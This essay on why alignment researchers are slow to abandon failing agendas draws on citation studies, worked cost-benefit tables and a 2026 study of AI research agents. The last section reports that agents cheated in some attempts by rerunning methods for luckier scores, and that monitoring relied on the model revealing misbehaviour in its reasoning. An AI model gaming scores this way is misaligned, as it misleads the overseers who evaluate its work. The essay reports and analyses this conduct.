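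After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. After five years, the increase had fully offset the loss. The increase was much larger, at about 38 per cent, for papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. Most of the additional papers came from people who had previously done little or no work in the subfield.

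The stars do not seem to have excluded outsiders deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and another three edited journals. After a star died, outsiders' publications rose by about 13 per cent where the star had been cited more than the median, but by only about 4 per cent elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. They also found suggestive evidence that outsiders still stayed away after the death if the subfield had formed around a narrow set of techniques.

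Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and alignment is a much younger field than those they studied. Some prominent alignment researchers have publicly given their own methods lower priority, as Neel Nanda did with sparse autoencoders, which may make it easier for others to move away from those methods. Newcomers could still be deterred from criticising a method, because in a small field they may hope to work for the people behind it.

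### Leaving without a decisive result

Results are often too ambiguous to force a decision. In December 2024, Daniel Tan explained in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* why he was moving from reverse-engineering models to "prosaic" work, by which he meant using experiments that don't depend on an existing theory of neural networks to study how models think.

Tan had spent six months on the work, including a training programme with Nanda. He had been convinced that circuits built from sparse autoencoder features would explain language models from end to end. His project on them showed some promise but little more, and when he looked for the circuits behind refusal in a small Gemma model, he largely found nothing interesting. Looking back, he didn't think these findings were very good or had taught him much about the specific questions. He changed his mind because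 of a more general impression that the insides of models are too messy for the field's theories.

Tan also gave reasons unrelated to the evidence. He lacked good mentors, managed his time poorly and, above all, lacked motivation, since he did not enjoy basic work on methods. The decision was harder because other people were becoming more optimistic and new types of sparse autoencoder seemed likely to fix some of the known flaws. He described himself as "very conflicted" and did not rule out coming back.

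Tan left about three months before Google DeepMind published its negative results, so those results can't have prompted him. He already had a place with a new mentor, Owain Evans, starting in January. The original paper on emergent misalignment, which Tan co-wrote, came out in February. One successful move is weak evidence about how moves usually turn out, and this one must have been easier because it was short and he had somewhere to go.

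### The cost of moving in the worked example

The earlier example of agendas A and B assumed that moving was free. After a negative test, A was worth 1.6 and B was worth 3, so the staff gained 1.4 by moving. If moving costs c, they gain 1.4 − c. The test comes out negative half the time, so its value is

0.5 × (1.4 − c) = 0.7 − 0.5c.

Once c reaches 1.4 the test is worth nothing, because the staff should stay with A whatever the result.

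| Cost of moving (c) | Gain from moving after a negative result | Value of the test | Staff should move if A's chance of being viable is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

So it can be reasonable to stay after a failure even if everyone agrees B is now the better agenda. But repeated failures remove this justification. A second negative result from an independent test of the same quality would cut A's chance of being viable to about 5 per cent and its value to about 0.5. Staff who would lose 2 units of value in the move itself should therefore stay after one failure and leave after two. For them, a single test has no value, but a pair is worth about 0.15.

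The quantity c should include only what moving would require from now on, such as months of retraining. The years already spent on A can't be recovered either way.

A researcher may also stay put when moving would benefit the field, because some of the losses fall mainly on the researcher. Suppose moving brings a gain of 1.4, but retraining takes away 0.5 and the researcher loses standing worth 1.0 to them. The researcher's losses total 1.5, which is more than the gain, so they stay. The field loses little when one person's standing falls, so for the field the move would have been worth about 0.9. A funder could change the decision by offering the researcher slightly more than 0.1 to move.

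Funders rarely pay for a change of direction. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. He also cautioned that the difficulty of changing direction does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Alignment funders could try such grants cheaply, for example by paying for three months of retraining without expecting a paper.

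### When it is right to be slow

Single results can be wrong, or narrower than they look. Nadaf, for instance, used a smaller model and could not reproduce one of the original comparisons on emergent misalignment. In the worked example, method A still has a 16 per cent chance of being viable after a negative test, so about one in six teams that dropped it at that point would be abandoning a viable method.

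Fixable flaws can also look fundamental at first. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests with rare features, one type of sparse autoencoder did far better than the other three, so someone who had tested only those three would have been too pessimistic about the method. If a repair is likely within months, researchers lose little by waiting for it, though waiting is harder to justify for those who expect dangerous systems within a few years.

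The best argument for slowness applies to the field as a whole. Suppose that exactly one of two methods, X and Y, can work, and that n units of effort on the right one succeed with probability 1 − exp(−n/5). The field has ten units to divide between the two methods.

| Units on X and Y | Chance of success if X is 60% likely to be the right method | Chance of success if X is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
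| 10 and 0 | 52% | 69% |
| 8 and 2 | 61% | 70% |
| 6 and 4 | 64% | 67% |

If each researcher asks only which method is more likely to work, they will all choose X, and the field will end up in the top row. With X at 60 per cent, the field then does 12 points worse than it would with a split of six and four. If a finding then raises X to 80 per cent, about two of the four units on Y should move to X and the other two should stay. Splitting the units matters most when the evidence is weak, since at 80 per cent the field does only about one point worse by putting everyone on X. On a problem so hard that ten units are nowhere near enough, the field does better by concentrating on X.

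This argument supports keeping some researchers on a weakened agenda, such as ambitious interpretability, but it doesn't support keeping whoever would find it hardest to move. Those researchers don't necessarily have the best ideas for rescuing the method. A funder who wants to keep two units on Y would do better to ask who has a promising plan for it.

### Whether AI agents make it cheaper to change

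An AI agent has no thesis to finish or reputation to protect. If agents can do alignment research, a laboratory could use them to try a rival method before asking any researchers to switch to it. The best evidence so far that they can is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the August study in which agents did better than 28 human researchers at reducing known alignment failures.

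For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than one human researcher would receive for seven hours. That total excludes the cost of the processors the agents trained on.

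The agents mostly followed the literature. On sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique. But on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once preference optimisation scored better. Preference optimisation trains a model on preferred and rejected answers.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 solutions on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

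The comparison with people favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. The check for lost abilities was also weak. It could miss a drop of about 11 points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says this monitoring worked partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, which future models may not do.

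Switching techniques to raise a fixed score is also much easier than switching agendas. In the study, someone had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. No comparable score exists for finding a goal that nobody has thought to look for, so the study doesn't show that agents could help a laboratory decide whether to leave that kind of work. Agents may even create a new form of inertia by making failures with good benchmarks so easy to work on that other failures seem not worth the effort.

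AI research agents could also narrow the range of approaches the field tries. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents with shared weights, data and training may make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do. Chen and colleagues tried to widen the search by accepting only methods that another model judged novel. In the audit, the resulting method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. Using agents built on different companies' models might also help, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

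People still have to interpret what the agents produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run generated a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through them often formed mistaken impressions. Cheap agents therefore help more with trying another method than with deciding whether it worked. A laboratory that uses them to choose between agendas would need to set aside staff time to check the results before it reassigns researchers.
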